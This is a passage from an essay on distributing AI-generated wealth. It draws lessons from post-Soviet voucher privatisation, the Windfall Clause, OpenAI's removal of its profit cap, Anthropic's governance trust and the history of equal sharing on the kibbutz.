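A few funds tried to discipline managers. One of the biggest, Alpha Capital, bought a tenth of a Moscow cake factory and campaigned for companies to pay dividends. The factory's managers lobbied the government to make Alpha sell its shares. In *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms*, Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski surveyed 148 funds, which made up 69% of the industry by size and held shares in about 5,000 companies. They concluded that the funds had relatively little influence because insiders dominated the companies.

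The Czech programme of 1992 to 1995 avoided this problem. It didn't reserve a majority of each company for staff. People paid the equivalent of $35 for their vouchers, and investment funds collected about 70% of the bidding points in the first round. Many Czech companies were therefore privatised with large outside owners who could challenge managers. The best-known funds belonged to Harvard Capital and Consulting, which was unrelated to the university. Its founder, Viktor Kožený, promised people ten times their money after a year and a day.

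Some of the people running the funds then robbed them. A fund manager might sell a company's best plant at a tenth of its value to a firm that the manager secretly owned. Czechs called this *tunelování*, or tunnelling, because the thieves emptied a company from the inside while it still looked sound from the outside. Kožený moved to the Bahamas, and in 2010 a Czech court tried him in his absence and convicted him of fraud.

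### Loans for shares

The voucher programme left the government with most of the control over Russia's oil and metals companies. By 1995 the government was short of money, and Yeltsin faced an election the following June. Several bankers offered to lend the government money and hold its shares in about a dozen large companies as security. If it didn't repay them, they could sell the shares.

The government auctioned the right to make each loan, but it let some of the bidders run the auctions. In the auction for 38% of Norilsk Nickel, a giant metals producer, the organisers rejected a bid of roughly twice the winning $170 million. The winning bank had helped to organise the auction. Menatep, Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank, got 45% of the oil company Yukos for $159 million. The government never repaid the loans, and the lenders sold the shares to their own firms.

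The timing gave the bankers a reason to keep their side of the bargain. They could sell the shares only after the election, and a Communist president would probably have cancelled the deal. So they backed Yeltsin with money and television coverage, and he won.

Kraakman, Black and Tarassova (2000), in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance*, judge Russia's whole privatisation effort a failure, although they had once favoured fast privatisation. They argue that fast privatisation leads to massive self-dealing, in which the people who control a company do business with themselves at its expense, unless the country already has good ways of preventing it. They report that Yukos's accounts for 1996 showed revenue of $8.60 per barrel of oil, about $4 less than it should have been. They also blame the loan auctions for giving dishonest owners the money to corrupt the government and block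 reforms.

The political scientist Daniel Treisman has argued that the loans mattered less than others think, because they covered only a small part of the shares on the market and explain little of Russia's inequality, and because the companies later did well.

The harder disagreement is over whether Russia had a better choice in 1992. Boycko and colleagues thought that waiting would mean no reform at all, and Kraakman and colleagues accept that managers would also have stolen from companies that stayed in state hands, though perhaps less. But Boycko and colleagues report that many Polish state companies began to reform without privatisation, once they faced competition, tight budgets and stricter banks. Poland postponed its own mass privatisation until 1995, and its economy did much better than Russia's in those years. The two countries differed in many other ways, but Poland's experience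 seems to weaken the case for haste.

### Would a ban on selling have helped?

Many Russians sold their vouchers for a few dollars or less. If they sold because they were poor, a rule against selling would have helped them. *AI 2040*'s shares are also tradable, so their holders could sell them for too little. Trammell and Ho mention limits on selling as an option for universal basic capital. Social Security already has a similar limit, since Americans can't borrow against their future payments.

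But poverty was only part of the reason. A share whose profits go almost entirely to insiders is worth little even to an owner willing to hold it. If selling had been banned, Russians would still own their shares but would have received almost nothing from them.

A ban on selling would also have protected bad managers from takeovers. Because people could trade vouchers, an outsider could collect enough to buy a large block of shares and challenge the people in charge. At ZIL, seven investors who seem to have had business ties bought 28% of the company this way.

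A better rule might let people swap shares in one company for shares in another but not for cash. Badly run companies would then lose their shareholders, and outsiders could still build up a large stake. But investors who wanted to buy people's shares for cash would have a strong reason to lobby for an exception, and parliament could usually repeal the rule.

### Who would watch the managers?

Small owners rarely find it worthwhile to watch a company. Suppose a company is worth $10 million but would be worth $15 million under an honest manager, and a campaign to replace the current one costs $20,000. Somebody who owns 0.01% of the company would gain only $500 if the campaign succeeded, so they won't pay for it. Only an owner with more than 0.4% would gain more than the campaign costs.

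Pooling votes in a fund solves this, because a fund with 10% of the shares would gain $500,000. But then someone has to watch the fund's managers too. Czech law let them charge about 2% of the fund's assets each year, so the manager of a fund with assets worth 100 would earn 2 a year. If the manager sold a plant worth 20 to their own private firm for 2, they would gain 18. The fund would shrink to 82, and the fee would fall to 1.64 a year.

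If the manager would keep the job after stealing, staying honest is the better choice only if the manager values next year's income at least 0.98 times as much as this year's. If investors would notice the theft and dismiss the manager, the threshold falls to 0.9. A manager who might soon retire abroad may not meet either threshold. Preventing theft requires a real risk of prison or of having to repay the money, so pooled voting still depends on courts.

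Letting people move their shares to a different fund helps a bit. But choosing a fund well takes work, and a person with a few hundred dollars at stake has little reason to do it. So advertising may decide who gets the votes, as it did for Kožený.

### A state fund, and who would direct it

Small shareholders also need courts that prevent controlling owners from stealing. A Russian management team that owned 17% of a company gained a dollar for every dollar it took from the company, and lost only 17 cents through its own shares. Anyone who sued faced slow, weak courts, and local politicians often sided with the managers.

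A state that owns half of a company can block the managers' plans, influence who sits on the board and send in tax inspectors, all without having to sue. But it protects other owners only if it wants to. The Russian state still held between a sixth and a fifth of the average privatised company in the surveys, and this did little for small owners. ZIL's boss asked Yeltsin to keep a special government share with a veto over major decisions, because it would protect the management from outside investors.

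Sanders's bill has several protections against capture. Commissioners could not own shares in AI companies, could not have worked for one in the two years before their appointment and could not join one for five years after leaving. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. They would have to publish every vote, and no more than four of the seven could belong to one party.

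These rules would stop the crudest bribery, but they wouldn't stop a party that held the presidency and both houses of Congress from controlling the commission. The president would appoint the commissioners, with the Senate's approval, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader (for four seats) and the Speaker of the House (for three). A party in that position could fill four seats with its members and the other three with friendly independents. The bill doesn't stagger the five-year terms, so all seven seats would tend to open up at about the same time.

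The commission would have wide discretion too. It is supposed to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, and its representatives on company boards could put those goals ahead of profit without being sued. They could use that freedom to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, or to keep a useless data centre open in an important senator's state, the kind of favour Boycko and colleagues expected politicians to demand. Citizens would pay for the favour through smaller dividends, and most would never hear about it.

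The American Action Forum, a think tank, objects that one federal body with one agenda would sit on the boards of companies that are supposed to compete. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate rivals' behaviour, but this would be hard to enforce when the same seven people vote at every company. Prospect warns that a state would find it difficult to regulate an industry in which it has invested. A safety rule that cut AI profits would also cut the public's dividend, so the government would have a reason not to adopt the rule.

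Norway's wealth fund limits this danger by investing only abroad and owning no more than about a tenth of a company's votes. A fund that bought small stakes in AI companies would be less tempting to politicians, but it couldn't restrain the companies, which Sanders also wants it to do.

Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) prefers a different kind of public ownership, in which public institutions build AI themselves. Its example, the Swiss public model Apertus, trails leading companies' models in performance but is more transparent and follows European copyright rules. Private companies would then have a competitor accountable to the public, and the state would have no stake in their profits. But Apertus would not pay anyone a dividend, and politicians could control it through its budget.

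## A company's promise to share: OpenAI's profit cap

Sanders's bill would force AI companies to hand over shares, but a company can also promise to share its profits before any law requires it. In 2019, seven years before it proposed a Public Wealth Fund, OpenAI capped what its investors could earn and promised everything above the cap to a charity. It removed the cap in October 2025, when the company was worth about $500 billion.

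### Why such a promise is cheap to make

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) develops the reasoning behind promises of this kind. An AI company would sign a contract to give away part of any profit so large that only an economically transformative breakthrough in AI could produce it. The rates work like income tax brackets, but they depend on profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

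| Profit as a share of gross world product | Part of the profit in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.4 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.3 trillion. That comes to about $488 billion.

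In 2019 this would have looked like a small commitment. O'Keefe and colleagues give the company a 1% chance of such profits, discount future money at 10% a year and arrive at an expected cost of $649 million. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave in cash. (Discounting at 10% over 41 years actually gives something closer to $1 billion, but that is still small for a big technology company.)

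The low expected cost also helps make the promise legal, because American courts judge a company's decisions by what its managers could expect at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was valued at $100 million. Zuckerberg later made more than $5.3 billion from them.

But Zuckerberg owned those options and had every reason to collect, whereas nobody in particular owns humanity's share of a windfall, so it's less clear who would insist that it be paid.

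### Why it is expensive to keep

Suppose a company is deciding whether to promise to give away $100 billion if it becomes extremely rich, which has a 1% chance of happening. The expected cost of the promise is $1 billion. The promise would also help the company hire idealistic staff and reassure regulators, which is worth $2 billion to it, so it makes the promise.

Then the company does become very rich. It now owes the full $100 billion and has already had most of the benefit of the goodwill. If lawsuits and angry employees would cost it $20 billion, it gains $80 billion by breaking its word. Anyone who foresees this should treat the promise as worth very little from the start.

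The two sides would probably settle. The company would pay up to $20 billion to avoid the lawsuits, so what the public gets depends on how much damage the public's defenders can do to the company, and hardly at all on how much the company originally promised.

A company might also avoid paying without breaking its word. If the company with $5 trillion in profits split in half, each half's profits would fall below 1% of gross world product, and together they would owe about $45 billion instead of $488 billion. If it split into twenty equal companies, they would owe nothing. A careful contract would add up the profits of related companies, but there are other ways to make profits look small. Yelizarova points out in *The Missing Institution* that companies can shift, hide or reinvest them.

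O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a windfall clause probably can't stop a company that intends to break it. They grant that a tax might be better overall, but a clause needs only one willing company instead of a political majority, and it can send money abroad. Valenti writes in *The Intelligence Dividend* that the clause has "mostly sat on the shelf", and would start with a small fee on the electricity that large AI data centres use. OpenAI's profit cap is the closest thing to a windfall clause that anyone has tried.

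### What OpenAI promised in 2019

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 it needed billions of dollars for computing power, which donors were unlikely to provide, so it created a company that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. The arrangement had several parts:

- The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors.
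- Anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.
- The nonprofit's board controlled the company, whose main legal duty was to the nonprofit's mission of making AGI benefit everyone.
- Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

A hundredfold cap on returns is generous. TechCrunch explained that someone who invested $10 million would reach it only after receiving $1 billion. OpenAI negotiated the caps separately with each investor. According to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, news outlets reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, though OpenAI had not acknowledged this. At that rate, a hundredfold cap would exceed six hundredfold after ten years.

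OpenAI also left itself a way out in the announcement, saying it was committed to its mission "legally and personally" but might update the structure "as the world changes".

### The nonprofit uses its power and loses

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The dispute was the clearest test of whether the nonprofit controlled the company, though it was not about the profit cap.

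The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman. But Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, offered jobs to him and to any employee who wanted to follow. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them also stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and only one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him kept a seat on the board.

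The employees' threat was believable because Microsoft had a job waiting for each of them, so they could leave without losing much. If the directors had held out, they would have controlled a company with almost no staff. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people will lose their leverage when companies no longer need their work. At OpenAI in 2023, workers still had that leverage, and they used it against the board that was supposed to represent the public.

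### How OpenAI removed the cap

The cap began to matter as OpenAI's value rose. The company was probably worth no more than about $3 billion in early 2019, so at its March 2025 valuation of $300 billion, the earliest investors would have been close to a hundredfold return on paper, or further from it if new shares had diluted theirs. The cap had not reduced their returns before then.

By then, new investors were also making their money conditional on a change. The funding round that SoftBank led in March 2025 could shrink from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year.

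In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a public purpose against its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would have received shares and given up control. Former employees and prominent academics objected publicly. In May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, but it still planned to remove the profit caps.

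OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft got about 27%, and employees and other investors got the rest. Investors' returns are no longer capped. The foundation can claim more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

Whether the foundation got a good deal depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose, for simplicity, that under the old rules investors and employees could have received at most $1 trillion in total before the nonprofit got anything.

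| Total the company ever pays its owners | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Foundation's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

Without the cap, the foundation is better off if OpenAI becomes a very large but otherwise ordinary company, and much worse off if it earns the enormous profits the cap was meant for. The extra shares would narrow the gap in the last row by an unknown amount. But if the caps really were going to rise by 20% a year, $1 trillion in caps would have become about $6 trillion in ten years, and the break-even point would have moved to over $8 trillion.

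Altman mainly argued that the old structure suited a world in which one AGI project might dominate, whereas OpenAI now had many strong competitors. Competing would take far more money than anyone had foreseen in 2019, and investors wanted ordinary shares. A foundation with $130 billion could also start giving money away long before the caps would have yielded anything. These arguments are reasonable for most futures.

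The critics replied that OpenAI had designed the cap for a future in which AI takes most jobs and one company earns an unprecedented fortune. That future may have become less likely for OpenAI in particular, but it is when the public would need the money most. Besides, OpenAI had raised many billions of dollars while the caps were in place, though its latest investors had backed it on the understanding that OpenAI would remove the caps.

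### Who could punish the change

The public can't normally sue a charity for abandoning its purpose, so state attorneys general do it on the public's behalf. Delaware's attorney general had power over OpenAI because the nonprofit was incorporated there, and California's because it was based there. Either could have delayed the restructuring in court, which would have put the SoftBank money at risk.

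This gave the attorneys general real bargaining power, and they won substantial concessions, although they didn't save the cap. The foundation still appoints the company's directors. Its safety committee can block a model's release, and directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security.

They also accepted a board whose independence is open to doubt. One critic counted four of the company's eight directors as plausibly not independent, because they worked for OpenAI or had business interests that might benefit from it. Nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. When the nonprofit negotiated the value of its claim to the excess profits, the same few people had duties to both buyer and seller.

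Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, went to court instead, arguing that OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. A federal judge declined to block the restructuring in March 2025. In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's $150 billion lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Musk was poorly placed to represent the public, since he runs a rival AI company and had offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025. The offer may still have helped the foundation by making it harder to argue that the nonprofit's claim was worth less.

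### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, gave an outside body power over its board instead of capping its investors' returns. That body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has up to five trustees, who are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, the trust owns a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, currently four of seven.

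Anthropic's trustees can't manage the company or set its strategy, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. They choose their own successors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body, but not like one for AI safety.

The seven founders hold another special share with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors, though they own only about a tenth of the ordinary shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the founders' share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in their joint holding company for 90 days. If most of them can't agree, the share votes the way the public's shares do.

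Investors therefore can't force Anthropic to put profit first, which is the main advantage of the founders' vote. But the founders also have a way around the trust. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), one of the trust's four directors is subject to a special rule. If the trust wants to appoint or remove that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to a vote of the employees. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of the founders, is on that committee, as reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters story. If employees voted to keep that director when the trust wanted a removal, the director and the founders' three would form a majority. Anthropic's employees could overrule the trust this way without threatening to resign, as OpenAI's employees had to do to overrule their board.

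It's harder to say how safe the trust itself is. Its share has no expiry date, but when Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust agreement was not public in early October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026). If the founders' shares count in such a vote, outside investors could hardly assemble a supermajority without them. The founders would also need allies, but far fewer than anyone else.

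The trust has no claim on Anthropic's profits, so the money for the public comes from separate promises. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company sold shares for $83 each in November, a price that makes the fund's shares worth about $70 billion. The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth roughly $110 billion at that price. Founders often hold on to shares because selling them means losing control, but Anthropic's founders would keep their 50.1% of the vote, so they have one less reason to break the pledge.

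Sarah Kreps, a technology policy expert at Cornell, told the Associated Press (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026) that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly. OpenAI has already faced that test. Anthropic has already set aside the shares it promised to the fund, so it would have to take them back to break that promise. It has more freedom to break its promises on safety, because nobody can easily measure whether it has kept them.

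### Moving the promise outside the company

The Windfall Trust is a project that aims to hold AI wealth on behalf of all humanity. It would pay the poorest people first and raise the income floor over time, according to Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*. Starting with the poorest makes sense while the money is limited. A sum the size of Anthropic's fund would provide a one-time payment of less than $9 to everyone in the world, or almost $90 to each of the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty.

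Yelizarova wants people to have a legal right to their payments, which Alaskans lack. Her example is the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, which shares casino revenue among its members. Each member gets between $3,000 and $6,000 twice a year. Tribal law protects these payments, and the tribe holds children's payments in trust until they grow up.

For funding, Yelizarova prefers shares to a promise of profits because shares are harder to evade. A company can't change what other people own as easily as it can amend its own promise. But the public would have to get the shares early, before anyone knows which companies will do best. She also considers requiring companies that replace much of their workforce with AI to pay into the fund or lose access to the best models. That would work only as long as the AI developers all enforced the rule, and any developer that stopped would win customers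 from its rivals. Taxes would be more dependable, but governments would have to agree to send some of the money abroad.

A later refinement of the Windfall Clause deals with the delay between a company's promise and any windfall. On signing, the company would issue special shares to a trust. These would pay out only after the company's other owners had received some enormous sum, and they would cost almost nothing at the time because that sum is so unlikely. If the windfall came, the trust could sue as an owner and would not have to persuade the company to honour an old promise.

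OpenAI's nonprofit had a very similar claim, to all profits above the caps, and still exchanged it for a 26% stake in the company. The trust would need enough money for lawyers and trustees who don't also work for the company or sit on its board. It would also need rules against selling the claim for too little, because a company expecting a windfall would have a strong incentive to make an offer. Trustees who knew less than the company about its next model might well mistake a low price for a good one.

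## The kibbutz: equal sharing with a right to leave

In a kibbutz, an Israeli cooperative village, members pooled everything they earned and shared it equally. No government or company decided whether to pay them. Members who put in more than they got out were best placed to break the arrangement, and they could do it legally by moving to the city. Even so, nearly every kibbutz shared equally for decades, until a debt crisis in the 1980s set off changes that led most to stop.

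Young Jewish immigrants, many of them socialists from eastern Europe, started the first kibbutz, Degania, in 1910. Members of a classic kibbutz owned almost nothing individually. The houses, factories and swimming pools belonged to the kibbutz, which provided food, clothing and medical care directly. A manager received no more than someone who washed dishes. Members ate together in a dining hall, and their children slept in a separate children's house.

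Members could leave at any time, but they got only a modest sum and lost their share of the property. Children who grew up on a kibbutz could generally stay. Outsiders had to apply, live there on trial for a year or two and then win a vote of the members.

In 1920 there were 12 kibbutzim (the plural of kibbutz) with 805 people. By 1950 there were 214 with about 67,000, and by 1987 there were 268 with 127,000. The population then fell to 117,400 by 1999. Kibbutz members made up 2.6% of Israel's Jews in 1995. For many years they had lived better than the average Israeli.

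### Why the best earners stayed

Equal sharing gives people bad incentives in three ways. Members may shirk because they keep little of what they produce. In a kibbutz of 400 people, someone who picks an extra $400 worth of oranges gets $1. The most productive members can earn more elsewhere, so they may leave. And people who expect to earn little have the most to gain from joining.

In *The Limits of Equality*, Ran Abramitzky (2007) argues that the kibbutz survived because it worked as a kind of insurance. Its founders were young people with similar prospects in a country where malaria could keep half of a kibbutz's workers in bed on a given day. Nobody knew who would turn out to be talented and who would fall ill, so everybody gained from a promise to share. Sharing became harder to sustain once the talented members learned who they were.

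Common property helped the kibbutz keep its members. Suppose that half of the young people on a kibbutz will be able to earn 100 a year, there or in the city, and the other half 60. Each also has property that brings in 25 a year. If they live separately, each will get either 125 or 85. If they pool everything, each is sure to get 105, which is the same on average and much less risky.

Once members know their abilities, the high earners could leave and earn 100, but their property would stay behind, so they are better off staying for 105. If the common property brought in only 10 a year for each member, equal shares would be 90 and the high earners would leave. To keep them, the kibbutz would have to pay them 100 each, which would leave 80 for each low earner, still 20 more than they could earn in the city.

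In this model, equal sharing lasts if the common property is worth at least as much to each member as the gap between a high earner's pay and the average, which here is 20. Higher pay in the city can therefore end the arrangement just as easily as a fall in the value of the common property. If high earners' pay rises to 130, the gap grows to 35, and property worth 25 is no longer enough.

(The model also implies that low earners would get 80 even if the high earners left, because they would take over the leavers' share of the property. A real factory that lost its engineers would probably be worth less.)

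Members had a real right to leave, but kibbutzim also made leaving harder in other ways. Members had no cash, so they couldn't save up to leave, and parents had nothing to give a child who wanted to go. For many years kibbutzim discouraged higher education. By the 1970s members could study subjects the kibbutz needed, such as agronomy, but not law, which would have been useful anywhere.

### Screening and gossip

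Kibbutzim tried to avoid attracting too many people who would earn little by taking in groups of young people from youth movements and the army, whose prospects were still unknown. Some tried a more open policy in the early 1980s, and members complained that the newcomers were less able. From the mid-1980s a central organisation screened applicants and turned away those with especially little education or skill.

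Screening protected members' incomes but excluded many of the people who most needed a community founded on equality. The Forward's *Why The Idea Of An Egalitarian Kibbutz Was Always A Myth* argues that kibbutzim shut out unskilled Israelis and Jews who were not Ashkenazi (of central or eastern European descent).

Social pressure discouraged shirking. People lived beside their workmates and ate with them every day, so they soon heard if someone was lazy. A veteran of Degania recalled that nobody said anything to one shirker, but the atmosphere in the dining hall that evening made him leave the next morning. Respected members got leadership jobs, which rewarded effort without money. They held these jobs for only a few years, which probably made it harder for one group to capture the management.

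The pressure seems to have worked better on hours than on effort. In all four censuses between 1961 and 1995, kibbutz members worked longer hours than other Jewish Israelis. But by 2005 many kibbutzim had given up equal sharing, and in a survey that year, members of the more equal ones reported a weaker work ethic around them, even among kibbutzim of similar wealth. They also reported a better social atmosphere.

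### Who left and who joined

To test whether the most productive members left, Abramitzky used a sample of Israelis whose 1983 and 1995 census answers the statistics office had linked. All kibbutzim still shared equally in those years. Of the 1,577 kibbutz members in the sample, 343 (about 22%) had left by 1995. Members with at least a high school education were 9.8 percentage points more likely to leave than those without. Members in high-skill jobs were over 8 points more likely to leave than others, and those in low-skill jobs were over 9 points less likely.

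Educated people tend to leave villages everywhere, but the pattern was stronger in kibbutzim than in other rural places. Still, a smaller share of people overall left kibbutzim than left other rural places, which fits the idea that common property kept some members from leaving. Those who left earned more in the city than similar people who had always lived there.

Only 90 of the 16,789 outsiders in the sample joined a kibbutz, and before joining they had earned about 20% less than those who stayed out. Even with careful screening, kibbutzim apparently couldn't detect everything that made an applicant a low earner.

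### The debt crisis

From the 1970s, kibbutzim borrowed heavily, partly to enlarge apartments so that children could sleep at home. Inflation was high and many of the loans were not indexed to it, so the debts were easy to repay. In 1985 the government stopped the inflation by setting very high interest rates and indexing loans, and many kibbutzim could not repay their debts. How badly each kibbutz suffered depended a lot on when it had borrowed and how its investments had turned out.

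The kibbutzim had guaranteed one another's debts. This works well when a few are in trouble and the others can help, but in 1985 many got into trouble at once. As part of the rescue that followed, the government and banks ended the mutual guarantee, and each kibbutz had to rely on its own wealth.

Kibbutzim with similar living standards had become richer or poorer largely by luck, which gave Abramitzky something close to an experiment. Among 184 kibbutzim, the richer ones were more likely to keep equal sharing. A one-standard-deviation increase in wealth raised the chance of keeping it from about 14% to 26%. Belonging to Artzi, the most socialist of the main kibbutz movements, raised it by slightly less, from 13.5% to 23%.

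Abramitzky concludes that economics mattered more than ideology. Wealth alone explains 14% of the differences in equality between kibbutzim, ideology alone explains 6%, and the two together explain 17%, which leaves most of the differences unexplained. A kibbutz's credit rating is also much easier to measure than its members' beliefs, for which the study had to rely on movement membership and votes for socialist parties.

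It is reasonable to call the crisis luck, though badly run kibbutzim may have borrowed more. Abramitzky, Ben-Porath and colleagues (2024), in *Can An Economic Crisis Shift Attitudes From Socialism to Capitalism*, tested a related worry, that less socialist kibbutzim had suffered more. They found that hard-hit and lightly hit kibbutzim had voted in much the same way before the crisis.

Kibbutzim with older members tended to give up more equality. Retired members lose when pay depends on work, but they relied on what younger members earned and would have lost even more if those members had left.

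By the early 2000s most kibbutzim had abandoned full equality, according to Abramitzky's count:

| How the kibbutz shared income | Number of kibbutzim |
|---|---|
| Equally | 39 |
| Mostly equally, with a small part based on each member's earnings | 29 |
| With a larger part based on earnings | 35 |
| "Safety net", with a still larger part based on earnings | 110 |
| Members kept their earnings and paid ordinary taxes | 3 |

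About 40 more kibbutzim were still debating what to do. Changing the system required an overwhelming majority of members and took, on average, about two years of argument.

The 39 kibbutzim that kept equal sharing suggest that this decline was not inevitable, though it may seem so to many economists, as Braude (2019) points out in *Review of “The Mystery of the Kibbutz”*, Abramitzky's later book. Some of the kibbutzim that never reformed started a movement to revive the old communal values, and many of them have since done even better, economically and socially. But they had also suffered less in the crisis, so their success doesn't show that the others could have done the same.

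### What changed when pay followed work

In kibbutzim that reformed, members who worked outside kept most of their wages, and those who worked inside got roughly what similar workers earned elsewhere. A kibbutz tax paid for a minimum income for old and low-paid members. The reforms cut the effective marginal tax rate on members' earnings from 100% to between 20% and 50%.

The losses for less educated members could be fairly small. *Supplement to “How Responsive Is Investment in Schooling”* (Abramitzky and Lavy, 2014) gives the wages in one kibbutz, where everybody earned 8,661 shekels a month before the reform. Afterwards, members with no more than a high school education averaged 7,980 and those with a master's degree averaged 10,060. The overall average did not change.

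Students responded to the reforms by studying harder. *How Responsive Is Investment in Schooling to Changes in Redistributive Policies* (Abramitzky and Lavy, 2014) compared 74 kibbutzim that reformed in 1998–2000 with 33 that waited until 2003–2004, looking at students who started tenth grade before and after the first group's reforms. Most kibbutz children went to schools outside the kibbutz with children from elsewhere, so a change in teaching is an unlikely explanation.

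High school completion rose by 3.3 percentage points more in the early group, although about 95% of its students were already finishing. Average scores in the national exams rose by 3.5 points, from about 71. The share of students qualifying for university rose by 6 percentage points, but that estimate is less certain. Later, students from the early group were more likely to go to academic and teachers' colleges and less likely to go to universities. So even the promise of higher pay had a modest effect in these communities, which already valued education.

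The reforms also seem to have raised living standards and the work ethic members perceived around them, according to *The Effect of Labor Market Liberalization on Political Behavior* (Abramitzky, Ben-Porath and colleagues, 2022). Members became less supportive of full joint ownership but more supportive of a safety net for the weak.

Before the crisis, over 90% of kibbutz votes went to left-wing parties. Abramitzky and colleagues found that the kibbutzim the crisis hit hardest then shifted to the right in national elections for more than twenty years. In market economies, by contrast, crises usually make people want more redistribution. People may lose faith in whichever system they live under when things go wrong. If so, a severe recession could weaken support for a national dividend even if the two were unrelated.

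### If machines did the work

The kibbutz studies are not about AI, so applying them to an economy run by machines is inference from a single case.

Shirking would matter much less if robots picked the oranges, because a member who stayed in bed would not leave the others with less. There would be less need for gossip or effort-based pay to keep people working. Most kibbutzim gave up equality to keep and motivate productive workers, and that reason would mostly disappear.

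Newcomers would become a bigger problem, however skilled they were. A new kibbutz member could at least contribute labor. Suppose that 440 people, the size of an average kibbutz, share machines that earn $44 million a year, or $100,000 each. If 60 people join without bringing machines, everyone's share falls to $88,000. Members would therefore have a reason to turn away people without capital, who would most need to join.

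Losing the people who own the machines would be far more serious than losing engineers was. In a community of 100 people where five each own machines that earn $10 million a year and the rest earn nothing, equal shares would be $500,000. An owner who left with the machines would keep $10 million, so to keep the owners from leaving, the common property would have to be worth $9.5 million a year to every member, or 19 times average earnings. In the earlier example, property worth a quarter of average earnings was enough, because people's skills differ much less than their fortunes.

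A community that owned its machines in common from the start would avoid this, just as an engineer who left a kibbutz could not take its factory. But people who control machines without owning them could also be a threat. AI software is easier to take than a factory, since someone with access can copy it.

Common ownership also has a drawback. Skilled kibbutz members could always earn a living elsewhere, which gave the others a reason to listen to them. If nobody's skills were worth anything outside, members who disliked how the managers ran the place might have nowhere to go.

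The value of the insurance that membership provides would depend on how well off outsiders were. As Israel grew richer and private insurance spread, people had less need of a kibbutz to protect them from bad luck. A generous national dividend would presumably have the same effect. If outsiders were poor, membership would be extremely valuable, but mainly to people the members had reason to reject.

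An agreement to share is also easier to reach before anyone knows who will earn the most, as with the Windfall Clause. The kibbutz founders made theirs at that stage. The present owners of AI companies already have a good idea that they will be among the top earners, so pooling their wealth with everyone else's is much less attractive to them.

### Volunteers, in small groups, with a friendly state

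Stanford Magazine applies the lessons of Abramitzky's research to cases ranging from families to governments setting tax and welfare policy. There are several reasons to be careful about extending them to the larger cases.

Kibbutz members were volunteers, and those who disliked the life could leave. Nye (2020), in *The Limits of the Commune*, attributes the kibbutzim's early success partly to the founders' ideological commitment and the special circumstances of Israel's founding, and partly to well-designed rules. Commitment faded among people who were born on a kibbutz and had not chosen to join one. A national scheme would have to include people who never believed in it.

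Kibbutzim were also small, ranging from fewer than 100 members to just over 1,000. Abramitzky found that size within this range made no difference to how equal a kibbutz stayed, but a country of millions is far outside it. The head of an AI company who had never met the people living on the dividend wouldn't be restrained by gossip, as kibbutz members were in the dining hall.

Finally, the state protected the kibbutzim. It leased them land, and for decades public bodies supported them because they settled the country, took in immigrants and helped to defend it. After the crisis, the government and the banks forgave a large part of their debts. No group of members could have seized a kibbutz by force, because Israel had police and courts. A national arrangement for sharing AI income would have no friendly state above it to support and protect it in these ways.

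State support for the kibbutzim weakened after the right-wing Likud party came to power for the first time in 1977. The kibbutzim had been core supporters of Likud's opponents, and the new government gave priority to settlements in the West Bank instead.

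## Communities people can leave and communes they could not

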